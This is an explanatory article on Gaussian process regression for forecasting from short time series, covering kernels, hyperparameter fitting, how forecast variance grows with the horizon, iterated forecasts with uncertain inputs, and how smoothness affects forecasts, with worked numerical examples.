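# Gaussian process regression for forecasting from short time series

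## What does Gaussian process regression do with a short time series?

Gaussian process regression, which geostatisticians call kriging, estimates an unknown function from a limited number of measurements. It gives a normal distribution for the function's value at each point, so every estimate comes with a variance. In a time series, the function is a signal that changes over time, the measurements are the readings taken so far, and a forecast is the estimate for some time after the last reading. A handful of readings can be enough for a usable forecast because the analyst supplies assumptions in advance about roughly how fast the signal varies, how far it strays from its average and how noisy the readings are.

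### From two normal variables to a distribution over functions

Suppose we measure a room's temperature at noon and at one o'clock, each as a departure from its long-run average and scaled to have variance 1. Before either reading, each value has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The two values also have a covariance, because a room that is warm at noon is usually still warm an hour later. If the covariance is 0.9 and the noon value is 1.5, the forecast for one o'clock moves to a mean of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, and its variance shrinks to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Roberts, Osborne and colleagues (2012) introduce the method through a similar two-variable case in *Gaussian Processes for Sequential Bayesian Inference*.

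The same argument applies to any finite number of times. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of times are jointly Gaussian, meaning they follow a single multivariate normal distribution. This is essentially the definition in the standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006). Since means and covariances determine a multivariate normal distribution, two functions specify the whole process. The mean function m(t) gives the expected value of the signal at time t before any data are observed. The kernel k(t, t′) gives the covariance between the signal's values at times t and t′.

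Most analysts subtract the average from the data and set the mean function to zero. Roberts and colleagues defend this practice because someone who does not know whether a trend points up or down has no reason to assume either. But the choice affects forecasts, because far from the data the forecast returns to the mean function. They fitted a few noisy points from a decaying signal twice, first with a flat mean and then with an exponentially decaying one whose rate and size they estimated. Both versions matched the observed points well, but only the version with the decay continued downward in the long-term forecast.

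### Kernels

The remaining modelling choices are in the kernel. In the table, r = |t − t′| is the gap between two times, σ_f² is the signal variance, ℓ is the length-scale, p is a period and c is a fixed time.

| Kernel | Formula | Functions it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | σ_f² exp(−r² / 2ℓ²) | Very smooth curves with derivatives of every order |
| Matérn 1/2 (exponential) | σ_f² exp(−r/ℓ) | Continuous but jagged curves with no derivative |
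| Matérn 3/2 | σ_f² (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ) | Curves with one derivative |
| Matérn 5/2 | σ_f² (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 r/ℓ) | Curves with two derivatives |
| Periodic | σ_f² exp(−2 sin²(πr/p) / ℓ²) | Curves that repeat exactly every p |
| Linear | σ_f² (t − c)(t′ − c) | Straight lines that cross zero at time c |

The Matérn kernels form a family indexed by a number ν, which controls smoothness, and they approach the squared exponential as ν goes to infinity. Rasmussen and Williams doubt that a finite, noisy data set can distinguish between values of ν of 7/2 or more, so practitioners mostly use the few members in the table. In the periodic kernel, unlike the others, ℓ is a dimensionless number that sets how wiggly the curve is within one cycle.

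Adding or multiplying two kernels gives another valid kernel. A sum describes a signal made of independent parts. Roberts and colleagues modelled tide heights from sensors on the south coast of England as the sum of a periodic part and a part for weather disturbances. The fitted period was about half a day, and the fitted time-scale of the disturbances was about two and a half hours. A product of a squared exponential and a periodic kernel describes a cycle whose shape drifts, so neighbouring cycles resemble each other more than distant ones do.

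Almost every application has three hyperparameters. The length-scale ℓ is the time over which the signal's values stay strongly correlated. Under the squared exponential kernel, two values one length-scale apart have correlation 0.61, and at three length-scales the correlation is 0.01. The signal variance σ_f² is the variance of the underlying signal around its mean function. The noise variance σ_n² is the variance of the measurement error added to each observation, and these errors are assumed to be normal and independent. Length-scales from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers define the kernel the same way. Roberts and colleagues write the squared exponential without the factor ½, so the same curve has a length-scale √2 times larger in their notation.

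### The forecast formulas

Suppose the window holds n observations y, taken at times Δt apart, and the mean function is zero. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between every pair of observation times, I the identity matrix, and k_h the column of n kernel values between the observation times and the forecast time, a horizon h beyond the last observation. Conditioning the joint normal distribution on the observations gives the signal at horizon h a normal distribution with

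> mean = k_hᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y
>
> variance = k(t_n + h, t_n + h) − k_hᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k_h

With one noise-free observation and unit variance, these reduce to the thermometer calculation. The mean is a weighted sum of the observations. The factor k_hᵀ gives more weight to observations that covary strongly with the signal at the forecast time. The inverse matrix discounts noisy readings and corrects for overlap, since two readings taken close together carry much of the same information. The first term of the variance is the uncertainty before any data, which equals σ_f² for every kernel in the table except the linear one. The subtracted term is the part of that uncertainty that the observations remove. It shrinks as the horizon lengthens, so the variance rises back toward σ_f² under a squared exponential or Matérn kernel. Both formulas describe the underlying signal. A forecast of the next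 *reading* has the same mean, but its variance is larger by σ_n².

### A forecast by hand

Take readings of 0.5 at time 0 and 1.0 at time 1, and forecast the signal at time 2. Use a squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 2 and σ_f² = 1, and a noise variance σ_n² = 0.1. Values one step apart then have covariance exp(−1/8) = 0.882, and values two steps apart have covariance exp(−1/2) = 0.607. With the noise added on the diagonal, the covariance matrix of the readings and its inverse are

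```
K + σ_n² I  =  [ 1.100  0.882 ]      inverse  =  [  2.551  −2.047 ]
               [ 0.882  1.100 ]                  [ −2.047   2.551 ]
```

The forecast time lies two steps from the older reading and one step from the newer, so k_h = (0.607, 0.882). Multiplying k_h by the inverse gives the weights:

- older reading: 2.551 × 0.607 − 2.047 × 0.882 = −0.26
- newer reading: −2.047 × 0.607 + 2.551 × 0.882 = 1.01

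The mean is −0.26 × 0.5 + 1.01 × 1.0 = 0.88. The sum can be regrouped as 0.75 times the latest reading plus 0.26 times the latest change, which explains the negative weight. The forecast pulls the last value a quarter of the way back to the average, then adds about a quarter of the recent rise. This trend adjustment follows from the smoothness of the kernel, without an explicit rule.

The variance is 1 − (−0.26 × 0.607 + 1.01 × 0.882) = 0.27 for the signal and 0.37 for a new reading. A 95% interval for the new reading runs from about −0.3 to 2.1. With no data, the interval would be −2.1 to 2.1, so the two observations remove about two-thirds of the variance but still leave a wide range.

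With the hyperparameters fixed, the predictive variance depends only on when the observations were made, not on their values. Replacing the readings 0.5 and 1.0 with 1.5 and −1.5 lowers the mean to −1.90 but leaves the variance at 0.27. Yet under this kernel a fall of 3 in one step is about 4.5 standard deviations, which would probably make an analyst start to distrust the model. Rasmussen and Williams, in the chapter *Regression*, trace the unchanged variance to the fact that, for any normal distribution, conditioning on a value moves the mean by an amount that depends on that value but reduces the variance by an amount that depends only on the covariances.

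With fixed hyperparameters, the width of the forecast intervals depends on when the measurements are taken, not on their values. An analyst can therefore work out how much a planned measurement would narrow the forecast before taking it. The drawback is that a calm window and a turbulent one with the same timing produce equally wide intervals unless their values lead to different hyperparameters.

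### Setting the hyperparameters

Analysts usually choose the hyperparameters that maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed data with the unknown function averaged out. Its logarithm has a closed form:

> log p(y) = −½ yᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y − ½ log |K + σ_n² I| − (n/2) log 2π

Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, calls the first term the data fit and the determinant term the complexity penalty. The data-fit term is strongly negative when the observations are implausible under the kernel, as with the fall from 1.5 to −1.5. The determinant |K + σ_n² I| measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible data sets. A short length-scale allows almost any sequence of values, so it spreads the probability thinly and incurs a larger complexity penalty. A very short length-scale therefore does not necessarily give the highest sum,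 even though it can fit the data almost perfectly. The last term is constant for a given n. Maximising the sum is also called type II maximum likelihood, and *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* (2026) recommends it as more tractable than putting a probability distribution on the hyperparameters and averaging over it.

Rasmussen and Williams show how a wrong length-scale affects the other hyperparameters. They generated data with ℓ = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed ℓ at 0.3 or 3 and chose the rest by maximizing the marginal likelihood. With ℓ = 0.3, the estimated noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005 because the signal was flexible enough to pass through every point, and the error bars widened quickly between the points. With ℓ = 3, it rose to 0.89, and the fit treated most of the variation as measurement error. The marginal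 likelihood was clearly higher at the true values than in either case.

Two observations are too few to support such a clear conclusion. The rounded values below are the terms and the resulting forecasts for time 2, given readings of 0.5 and 1.0, with the signal variance fixed at 1 and the noise variance at 0.1.

| ℓ | Data fit | Complexity term | Log marginal likelihood | Forecast mean | Variance of the signal |
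|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.46 | 0.09 | −2.21 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 2 | −0.57 | 0.42 | −1.99 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 4 | −0.75 | 0.65 | −1.93 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| 100 | −0.89 | 0.78 | −1.95 | 0.71 | 0.05 |

As ℓ grows, the data fit worsens because a slowly varying signal is less likely to rise by 0.5 in one step, but the complexity term improves by nearly the same amount. The data are only about 1.3 times as probable under the best length-scale in the table as under the worst, but the forecast variance differs more than tenfold. Maximising the marginal likelihood on so little data can therefore pick a length-scale that fits chance features of the sample.

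All these formulas require factorising an n × n matrix, so the computation grows with the cube of n. For a window of 100 observations, the factorisation takes roughly 170,000 arithmetic operations, which a laptop completes in well under a second.

### What makes a series short

How much we can learn from a short series depends on the number of observations and on how many length-scales they span. A window of n readings taken Δt apart covers a time of (n − 1)Δt. According to Rasmussen and Williams, a signal with a squared exponential kernel of length-scale ℓ crosses its mean from below 1/(2πℓ) times per unit of time on average, or about once every 6.3 length-scales. A window much shorter than that usually holds less than one full swing.

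What an analyst can learn from ten readings depends on their spacing relative to the length scale ℓ. If they are 0.1ℓ apart, they cover 0.9ℓ. The analyst can then estimate the signal's current level and slope well, and averaging over neighbours removes much of the noise, but the readings in effect show only part of one swing and give little basis for judging how large the swings normally are. If the readings are 3ℓ apart, they cover 27ℓ, enough for about four upward crossings of zero. This makes the amplitude easier to judge, but the forecast one step ahead is nearly worthless. Neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.01, so the forecast mean is close to zero and the variance close to σ_f², whatever the readings were.

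Kitagawa (2026), in *Gaussian Process Modeling of Time Series*, uses a record of a ship's roll at sea as a test case, and this record is closer to the widely spaced kind. It has 200 readings, and a squared exponential kernel fitted to all of them has a length-scale of about 2.4 sampling steps, so the record spans more than 80 length-scales. Kitagawa kept 70, 50 or 30 readings, spread over the whole record, and reconstructed the rest. With 70 or 50, the reconstruction followed the main features of the record well. With 30, the average gap was almost seven steps, close to three length-scales, and finer features disappeared. The estimated length-scale also fell, from about 2.9 with 70 or 50 readings to 1.7 with 30. Filling these gaps is easier than forecasting because there are data on both sides of each missing value.

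The spacing and span of the data also limit which length-scales they can distinguish. According to Stan's *Gaussian Processes*, a chapter in the user guide to the Stan programming language, the likelihood goes flat once the length-scale ℓ drops below the smallest gap between observations, because neighbouring values are then practically independent. When ℓ exceeds the span of the data, the fitted curve is close to a straight line, and lengthening ℓ further has little effect on the likelihood. An evenly spaced series of n readings therefore carries information about ℓ mainly between the spacing Δt and the span (n − 1)Δt. For ten readings, that range covers a factor of nine. For the two readings at times 0 and 1, the spacing and span are both 1, so the choice of length-scale depends almost entirely on the analyst's prior assumptions.

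## What happens to the forecast and its variance as the horizon grows?

The forecast from the readings 0.5 and 1.0 was for one step past the last reading. To forecast further ahead, an analyst can keep time as the model's input and put a later time into the same formulas, reusing the same matrix inverse for every horizon. Alternatively, the analyst can fit a model that predicts the next value from the last few and apply it repeatedly. Roberts and colleagues call the first approach curve fitting and favour it for much time-series work because it takes the timing of the observations into account. Control engineers, who want to know how a plant will respond to a planned sequence of actions, often use the second.

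When time is the input, the kernel and the observation times determine how the variance grows with the horizon. In step-by-step forecasting, this growth also depends on how the analyst handles the uncertainty of the intermediate forecasts, and the simplest treatment makes the variance far too small.

### Time as the input

The table continues the earlier example, with a squared exponential kernel, ℓ = 2, σ_f² = 1 and σ_n² = 0.1.

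| Horizon h | h in length-scales | Mean | Variance of the signal | Variance of a new reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The mean rises slightly at first, continuing the recent trend, then falls back to the prior mean of zero. Only the column k_h changes from row to row. The squared exponential kernel is stationary, so the covariance between two times depends only on the gap between them, and it shrinks towards zero as the gap widens. Every entry of k_h therefore shrinks towards zero as h grows, so the mean returns to the prior mean and the variance approaches σ_f² for the signal and σ_f² + σ_n² for a new reading.

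The length-scale determines how quickly the forecast returns to the prior. In the example, the mean has lost about a fifth of its starting value at one length-scale ahead and four-fifths at two. At three, the 95% interval for a new reading runs from −2.1 to 2.1, the same as before any data. A fair rule is therefore that the data's influence on a stationary forecast starts to fade about one length-scale ahead. With a smooth kernel, a longer window of closely spaced, precise readings can delay the return.

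The noise variance adds 0.1 in every row, which matters most at short horizons. A new reading has more than twice the variance of the signal at horizon 0, but only a tenth more at horizon 6. The signal's variance is the right one for someone who wants to know a room's true temperature, while someone who will check the forecast against a thermometer needs the variance of a new reading. Comparing the signal's variance with errors measured on noisy readings makes a good model look overconfident at short horizons.

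### The exponential kernel without noise

For the exponential kernel, σ_f² exp(−r/ℓ), and noise-free readings, the forecast formulas collapse to something an analyst can compute by hand. The gap between the forecast time and an observation at t_i equals h plus the gap between t_i and the last observation. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, each entry of k_h is exp(−h/ℓ) times the covariance between that observation and the last one. In other words, k_h is exp(−h/ℓ) times the last column of K. Multiplying by K⁻¹ then leaves a weight of exp(−h/ℓ) on the last observation and a weight of zero on all the others:

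> mean = exp(−h/ℓ) y_n
>
> variance = σ_f² − exp(−h/ℓ) × σ_f² exp(−h/ℓ) = σ_f² (1 − exp(−2h/ℓ))

The forecast variance is already 18% of its upper limit, σ_f², at h = 0.1ℓ. It reaches 63% at half a length-scale and 86% at one length-scale, where the forecast mean is only 37% of the last value. At two length-scales the variance is 98% of the limit.

A process with this kernel is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a constant pull towards its average. Williams (2006), in *A Tutorial Introduction to Stochastic Differential Equations*, notes that predicting such a process requires only the nearest observations in time, provided there is no noise. With noise, older readings also help to estimate the current level. If the current value of the signal has variance P given a noisy window, the forecast variance is σ_f²(1 − exp(−2h/ℓ)) + P exp(−2h/ℓ). For a single reading with σ_n² = 0.1σ_f²,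 P is about 0.09σ_f². Noise then raises the forecast variance from 0.18σ_f² to 0.26σ_f² at h = 0.1ℓ, but only from 0.86σ_f² to 0.88σ_f² at h = ℓ. Under this kernel, reducing measurement noise therefore improves short forecasts much more than long ones.

The forecast can also oscillate around the mean as it returns to it. Williams also gives the kernel of a weakly damped oscillator driven by random shocks, which is a cosine-like wave whose amplitude decays exponentially. Under that kernel, the forecast crosses the mean several times, while its variance still rises to a fixed limit.

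### Kernels without a level to return to

The variance levels off because the analyst chose a kernel with a fixed average and spread. Other kernels represent different assumptions about the far future. In the table, q is the rate at which random shocks add variance.

| Kernel | Long-range mean | Long-range variance of the signal | Assumption about the far future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, Matérn | Prior mean | Levels off at σ_f² | The signal varies around a fixed average within a fixed range |
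| Brownian motion, q min(t, t′) | Last value | Grows in proportion to h | The signal drifts, and no level pulls it back |
| Integrated Brownian motion | Continues the latest slope | Grows as h³ | The slope itself drifts without limit |
| Linear | Continues one straight line | Grows as the square of the distance from c | The line never bends, and only its slope is unknown |
| Periodic | Repeats the cycle | Repeats with the cycle | The same cycle recurs forever |

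Brownian motion's changes after the last reading are independent of everything before it. If that reading is noise-free, the forecast therefore depends on the window only through its last value, and the variance is qh. With q = 2σ_f²/ℓ, this variance is close to the exponential kernel's at short horizons, 0.20σ_f² against 0.18σ_f² at h = 0.1ℓ. The two variances are 2σ_f² and 0.86σ_f² at h = ℓ, and 10σ_f² and σ_f² at h = 5ℓ. A window much shorter than ℓ holds little information about which kernel is right, so the analyst has to choose from knowledge of the process, such as whether anything physically holds the signal near an average.

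In integrated Brownian motion, the slope of the signal follows Brownian motion, with variance growing at rate q. If the window determines the current level and slope exactly, the forecast variance at horizon h comes only from later shocks to the slope and equals qh³/3, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight. If the current slope instead has variance s², this adds s²h², which can be the larger term at moderate horizons when a short window of noisy readings determines the slope poorly.

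The linear kernel allows no later shocks. Its only unknown is the slope, whose variance after n noisy readings is 1/(1/σ_f² + Σ(t_i − c)²/σ_n²). The forecast variance is the slope variance times (t_n + h − c)². Precise readings make the slope variance tiny, so the forecast variance can stay small even at long horizons. Such a confident forecast is reasonable only if the analyst has good grounds for believing that the trend is straight.

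Under a periodic kernel, signal values a whole number of periods apart have correlation 1. The forecasts one period and a hundred periods after the last reading therefore have the same mean and variance as the estimate of the signal at the last reading. The variance is large only at points in the cycle that the observed window does not cover. Under the product of a periodic and a squared exponential kernel, the forecast repeats for a while and then returns to the prior mean.

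Fendick, in *Gaussian Processes for Local Polynomial Forecasting of Time Series*, argues that when the history is short and the horizon is long relative to it, forecasting amounts to extrapolating the trend. Fendick measures the series from its first reading and uses the kernel s(α − βt) for times s ≤ t, where α and β are constants to estimate. For a single series whose last reading is x_n at time t_n, the forecast is a straight line from x_n with slope x_n/t_n − α/x_n, which is the average slope over the window minus a correction that grows with the estimated size of the random steps. Beyond the window, the fitted kernel can stop being a valid covariance, in which case Fendick substitutes the nearest valid matrix. The mean is then still usable, but its variance is less trustworthy.

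### Forecasting step by step

Step-by-step forecasting places the Gaussian process on a rule f that maps the last L values of the series to the next one. The length-scales now measure differences between values, in the units of the data. This approach can capture nonlinear behaviour, such as a population that crashes whenever it passes a threshold, provided the series has shown that behaviour before. In a recent example, *Improving the Predictability of the Madden-Julian Oscillation at Subseasonal Scales* (2025) forecasts a slow tropical weather pattern from the past 40 or 60 days of two indices.

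A middle course is to train a separate model for each horizon, mapping the last L values directly to the value k steps later. According to the review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), the advantage of these direct models is an exact Gaussian forecast at each horizon. Girard, Rasmussen and colleagues, in *Gaussian Process Priors With Uncertain Inputs*, argue for iterating a one-step model instead, because a direct model serves only one horizon and needs more training data as the horizon grows. That need is harder to meet with a short series, since thirty readings with L = 3 yield 27 examples for a one-step model but only 18 for a ten-step model.

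The iterated forecast has its own difficulty, because after one step the model's input includes a forecast instead of an observation. The easy solution, which Girard and colleagues call the naive method, is to feed back the mean as if it had been observed. Its effect on the variance can be worked out for a first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1), whose rule is known exactly: the next value is φ times the current one plus a random shock. Roberts and colleagues identify the exponential kernel as the continuous-time equivalent of this model. With readings 0.1ℓ apart, φ = exp(−0.1) = 0.905 and the shock has variance 0.18σ_f².

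Each step multiplies the variance of the previous value by φ² and adds the variance of a new shock. The correct variance after two steps is therefore 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.33 of σ_f². After ten steps it is 0.86σ_f², which matches the exponential-kernel formula for h = ℓ. The naive method omits the variance carried over from earlier steps, so its variance stays at 0.18σ_f² at every step. By step ten this is nearly five times too small, and a nominal 95% interval would contain only about 63% of outcomes.

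### Passing the uncertainty on

Girard and colleagues treat the fed-back values as random inputs with a normal distribution. Let μ(x) and σ²(x) be the mean and variance that the Gaussian process gives for a known input x. When x is itself uncertain, averaging over it gives

> mean = E[μ(x)]
>
> variance = E[σ²(x)] + Var[μ(x)]

The first variance term is the model's ordinary uncertainty, averaged over the possible inputs. The second, which the naive method omits, is the variance in the prediction caused by uncertainty about the input. For a single uncertain input with variance S, a Taylor expansion approximates the second term as S times the squared slope of μ. A steep μ therefore amplifies the input's uncertainty, while a flat one reduces it.

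The full distribution of the output is generally not normal, since a curved rule distorts a bell curve. Girard and colleagues replace it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, a step known as moment matching, and use that as the input to the next step. For the squared exponential kernel they can compute both moments exactly. With one input, a kernel length-scale w and unit signal variance, the covariance with a training point x_j becomes

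> (1 + S/w²)^(−1/2) exp(−(m − x_j)² / 2(w² + S))

where m is the mean of the uncertain input. Input uncertainty thus acts like a longer length-scale combined with a weaker kernel. As S grows, this covariance shrinks and the forecast mean drifts back towards the prior mean, so reversion to the mean appears here too.

The calculation starts from L observed values. After one step, the newest input is a prediction with a mean and a variance. The method adds the noise variance to this variance because the model's inputs are noisy readings. After L steps, every input is uncertain, and the method also tracks the covariances among them.

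The first experiment used the Mackey–Glass series, a chaotic series from a model of physiological control. Girard and colleagues trained on 100 points drawn at random from a series of 8,000, with 16 past values as inputs, and forecast 100 steps ahead from 500 test points. They compared exact moments with the Taylor expansion, which takes less computation, and with sampling, which approximates the averaging by random draws.

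| Method | Absolute error | Squared error | Minus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact moments | 0.457 | 0.340 | 0.847 |
| Taylor expansion | 0.541 | 0.461 | 1.130 |
| Sampling | 0.489 | 0.377 | 0.898 |

Lower is better in every column. If the series was normalised to unit variance, as is usual, always forecasting its average with that variance would score about 1 on squared error and 1.42 on the minus log score. By that comparison, all three methods still had some skill after 100 steps. Exact moments did slightly better than sampling, though the sampling used only 50 draws. The normal approximation seems to have worsened the scores only slightly here.

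The second experiment compared the Taylor version with the naive method on a simulated pH neutralisation process, in which a control signal regulates acidity. The model took the last eight pH values and the last eight control inputs, and learned from 1,228 examples. At ten steps ahead, the average minus log score was 0.62 for the Taylor version, which passes the uncertainty on, and 1980.2 for the naive method. This version of the correction leaves the naive mean unchanged, so the whole gap comes from the variances. A score near 1980 implies a root-mean-square error of roughly 63 predicted standard deviations, although a few extreme cases could account for much of that average.

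Later comparisons confirm that naive forecasts understate the variance and suggest that the correction can overstate it. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty on the Inputs of Gaussian Process Models* (2014) reports that naive forecasts of a chaotic series start well, but once they deviate from the true values, the model carries the error forward and amplifies it. *Semi-described and semi-supervised learning with Gaussian processes* (2015) forecasts such a series 1,110 steps ahead and also finds the naive variance too small. The method of Girard and colleagues was more robust but perhaps overestimated the uncertainty, and its errors were higher than those of the paper's own method for uncertain inputs.

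Any scheme that treats the steps as separate still ignores that the unknown rule f is the same at every step. If the fitted rule is slightly too high for some input, it is too high each time the series returns there, and such errors accumulate instead of cancelling. The 2025 review makes the related point that iteration implicitly neglects correlations between non-consecutive states.

Practitioners still accept these approximations for speed. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), on the control of batch processes, uses a first-order Taylor approximation and treats the predicted states as independent of one another. A controller has to recompute its forecasts at every decision, so it benefits from a formula that is quick to compute.

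### Sampling whole futures

Sampling avoids the assumption that the forecast stays normal. Pérez Orozco, Abbati and Roberts (2018), in *MOrdReD*, used it on a benchmark of 45 data sets. They computed the one-step forecast from the last 100 values, drew a random value from it, appended that value to the input and repeated until they reached the horizon. For each series, they drew 100 trajectories of 1,000 steps, which required 100,000 one-step forecasts, and computed the mean and variance across trajectories at each step.

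The trajectories can also show shapes that a single normal distribution cannot. If a system is about to tip either way, half of them may end high and half low, while moment matching would put the most likely value in between, where none of them end. Pérez Orozco and colleagues therefore also fitted a mixture of up to five normal distributions at each step. But sampling alone did not make the uncertainty reliable. In their benchmark, the Gaussian processes came closest to their neural network on accuracy but had the worst calibration of all the methods, even though every series had at least 10,000 observations.

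*Probabilistic forecast of nonlinear dynamical systems with uncertainty quantification* (2023) uses similar chains of draws. It points out that the stated uncertainty becomes large when the inputs approach the edge of the region covered by the training data, which is a useful warning sign. A short series covers only a small region, so its simulated futures may leave it within a few steps.

### A forecast as a function of its origin and horizon

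In *Augmented Functional Time Series Representation and Forecasting with Gaussian Processes*, Chapados and Bengio use variables other than time without iterating the forecast. They forecast the whole price path of commodity spreads, the price difference between two futures contracts on related goods or delivery dates, from 200 days before maturity. Economic data and current prices help such a forecast, but a model with time as its only index needs their future values, which are unknown when the forecast is made. Chapados and Bengio also object that the method of Girard and colleagues does not easily accommodate outside variables and requires evenly spaced data.

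Chapados and Bengio give the Gaussian process two time inputs, the date a forecast is made and the distance to the date it predicts. The other inputs keep the values they had on the forecast date. Training examples pair past forecast dates with what happened at various horizons, so the model learns how far ahead each input remains informative. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the series length, so to limit computation they kept about one forecast date a week and 15 horizons for each.

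A single calculation gives both the variances of the forecasts and the covariances between horizons. A trader who plans to buy on one future date and sell on another needs the covariances, because the risk lies in the difference between two uncertain prices. With an exponential kernel, forecasts for horizons ℓ and 1.1ℓ have variances of 0.86σ_f² and 0.89σ_f² and a covariance of 0.78σ_f², so their difference has a variance of only 0.19σ_f². Treating the forecasts as independent would give 1.75σ_f².

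On three spreads in soybeans, soybean meal and wheat, the full model had significantly lower squared error than both a Gaussian process with a single time input and an AR(1) model. Its advantage in log score was clear only for wheat. On the two soybean spreads, the differences in log score could be due to chance, and the AR(1) model, with its simple formula for the variance, did about as well. The full model also had price and economic data that the single-input model lacked, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the time inputs. The results are better evidence for the accuracy of the forecast path than for the width of its intervals.

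## Why are smooth signals easier to forecast than strongly fluctuating ones?

A forecast of a smooth signal can use both its latest value and its slope, but a rough signal has no well-defined slope. People also call a signal strongly fluctuating when it varies quickly or when its measurements contain large errors. Roughness, speed and measurement noise each increase forecast error in a different way, and collecting more data removes only some of that error.

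### Fast, rough and noisy signals

A signal is fast if its length-scale ℓ is short compared with the spacing Δt between readings. When readings are several length-scales apart, neighbouring values are almost uncorrelated, so smoothness hardly helps to forecast the next one. Measuring more often makes the next reading easier to forecast, mainly because that reading comes sooner. If ℓ is one hour, a forecast for tomorrow is nearly useless however often the analyst measures today.

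A rough signal is hard to forecast even a small fraction of a length-scale ahead. Under the exponential kernel, a forecast from noise-free readings uses only the last one, so a longer window cannot reduce the forecast variance at h = 0.1ℓ below 0.18σ_f². This variance comes from shocks that occur after the window ends.

Measurement noise is different because its errors average out over many readings. Suppose the noise variance equals the signal variance, the kernel is again exponential, and a long window of readings is spaced 0.1ℓ apart. The forecast of the signal 0.1ℓ ahead then has a variance of 0.43σ_f². Readings ten times closer together reduce this to 0.28σ_f². Even denser readings can bring the variance closer to 0.18σ_f² but not below it, because the remaining variance comes from the signal's roughness.

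### The Matérn family as a scale of smoothness

The parameter ν of a Matérn kernel controls how rough the signal is. The kernel's spectral density, which describes how the signal's variance is divided among frequencies ω, is proportional to (a² + ω²)^(−ν − 1/2), where a = √(2ν)/ℓ and ℓ is the length scale. A smaller ν leaves more of the variance at high frequencies. According to *Parsimonious Compactly Supported Covariance Models in the Gauss Hypergeometric Class* (2025), the signal has m derivatives exactly when ν > m. A derivative here is the mean-square limit of the average rate of change over a gap as the gap shrinks.

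*Some Theory for the Analysis of Random Fields* derives this rule from the spectral density. Differentiating a wave of frequency ω multiplies its amplitude by ω and its variance by ω², so the variance of the m-th derivative is the integral of ω^(2m) times the spectral density. At high frequencies this product behaves like ω^(2m − 2ν − 1), so the integral is finite only if ν > m.

| Kernel | ν | Spectral density at high frequencies | Derivatives | Noise-free forecast variance at short horizons |
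|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1/2 | ω⁻² | None | Proportional to h |
| Matérn 3/2 | 3/2 | ω⁻⁴ | One | Proportional to h³ |
| Matérn 5/2 | 5/2 | ω⁻⁶ | Two | Proportional to h⁵ |

The last column assumes a window of very closely spaced readings. Halving the horizon then divides the variance by 2 for the exponential kernel, by 8 for Matérn 3/2 and by 32 for Matérn 5/2.

A signal with an exponential kernel has no derivative, so two noise-free readings cannot give a stable estimate of its slope. The typical estimate (its standard deviation) is 4.4σ_f per length-scale ℓ if the readings are 0.1ℓ apart, 14σ_f if they are 0.01ℓ apart and 45σ_f if they are 0.001ℓ apart. The estimate grows without limit as the gap shrinks, so it measures only the latest shocks. Under the Matérn 3/2 kernel, the typical estimate instead approaches √3σ_f ≈ 1.73σ_f per length-scale, which is the standard deviation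 of the signal's actual slope.

### What the slope adds to a forecast

Suppose the analyst knows both the value f and the slope f′ of a Matérn 3/2 signal at the last reading. Set σ_f² = 1 and λ = √3/ℓ, so the kernel is (1 + λr) exp(−λr). Differentiating it gives the quantities that the forecast needs:

- The value has variance 1, the slope has variance λ², and the two are uncorrelated at any single time.
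- The covariance between the future value and the present value is (1 + λh) exp(−λh).
- The covariance between the future value and the present slope is λ²h exp(−λh).

Because the value and slope are uncorrelated, each contributes separately. Its weight in the forecast is its covariance with the future value divided by its own variance, and it removes the squared covariance divided by that variance:

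> mean = exp(−λh) [(1 + λh) f + h f′]
>
> variance = 1 − exp(−2λh) [(1 + λh)² + λ²h²]

*State-space representation of Matérn and Damped Simple Harmonic Oscillator Gaussian processes* (2021) gives the same expressions for a model that moves from one reading to the next. *State Space representation of non-stationary Gaussian Processes* (2016) treats the Matérn 3/2 signal as the solution of the second-order differential equation f″ + 2λf′ + λ²f = white noise. This equation describes a heavily damped spring pushed by random forces. Once the spring's present position and velocity are known, earlier readings add nothing to the forecast. *Learning Coupled Subspaces for Multi-Condition Spike Data* (2024), which uses this kernel to model recordings from nerve cells, tracks the same two quantities.

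The table gives the forecast variance as a share of σ_f². The middle column uses the Matérn 3/2 kernel without the slope.

| Horizon | Exponential, from the last value | Matérn 3/2, from the last value | Matérn 3/2, from the last value and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1ℓ | 0.18 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| 0.5ℓ | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| ℓ | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 2ℓ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

A tenth of a length-scale ahead, the forecast variance for the smoother signal is about 1/34 of that for the rough one. Part of this reduction comes from knowing the current value, since a smooth signal cannot move far in a short time. Knowing the slope as well divides the remaining variance by five. The weight on the slope, h exp(−λh), is largest at h = 0.58ℓ and then declines. Two length-scales ahead, the forecast variance is almost the same for both signals.

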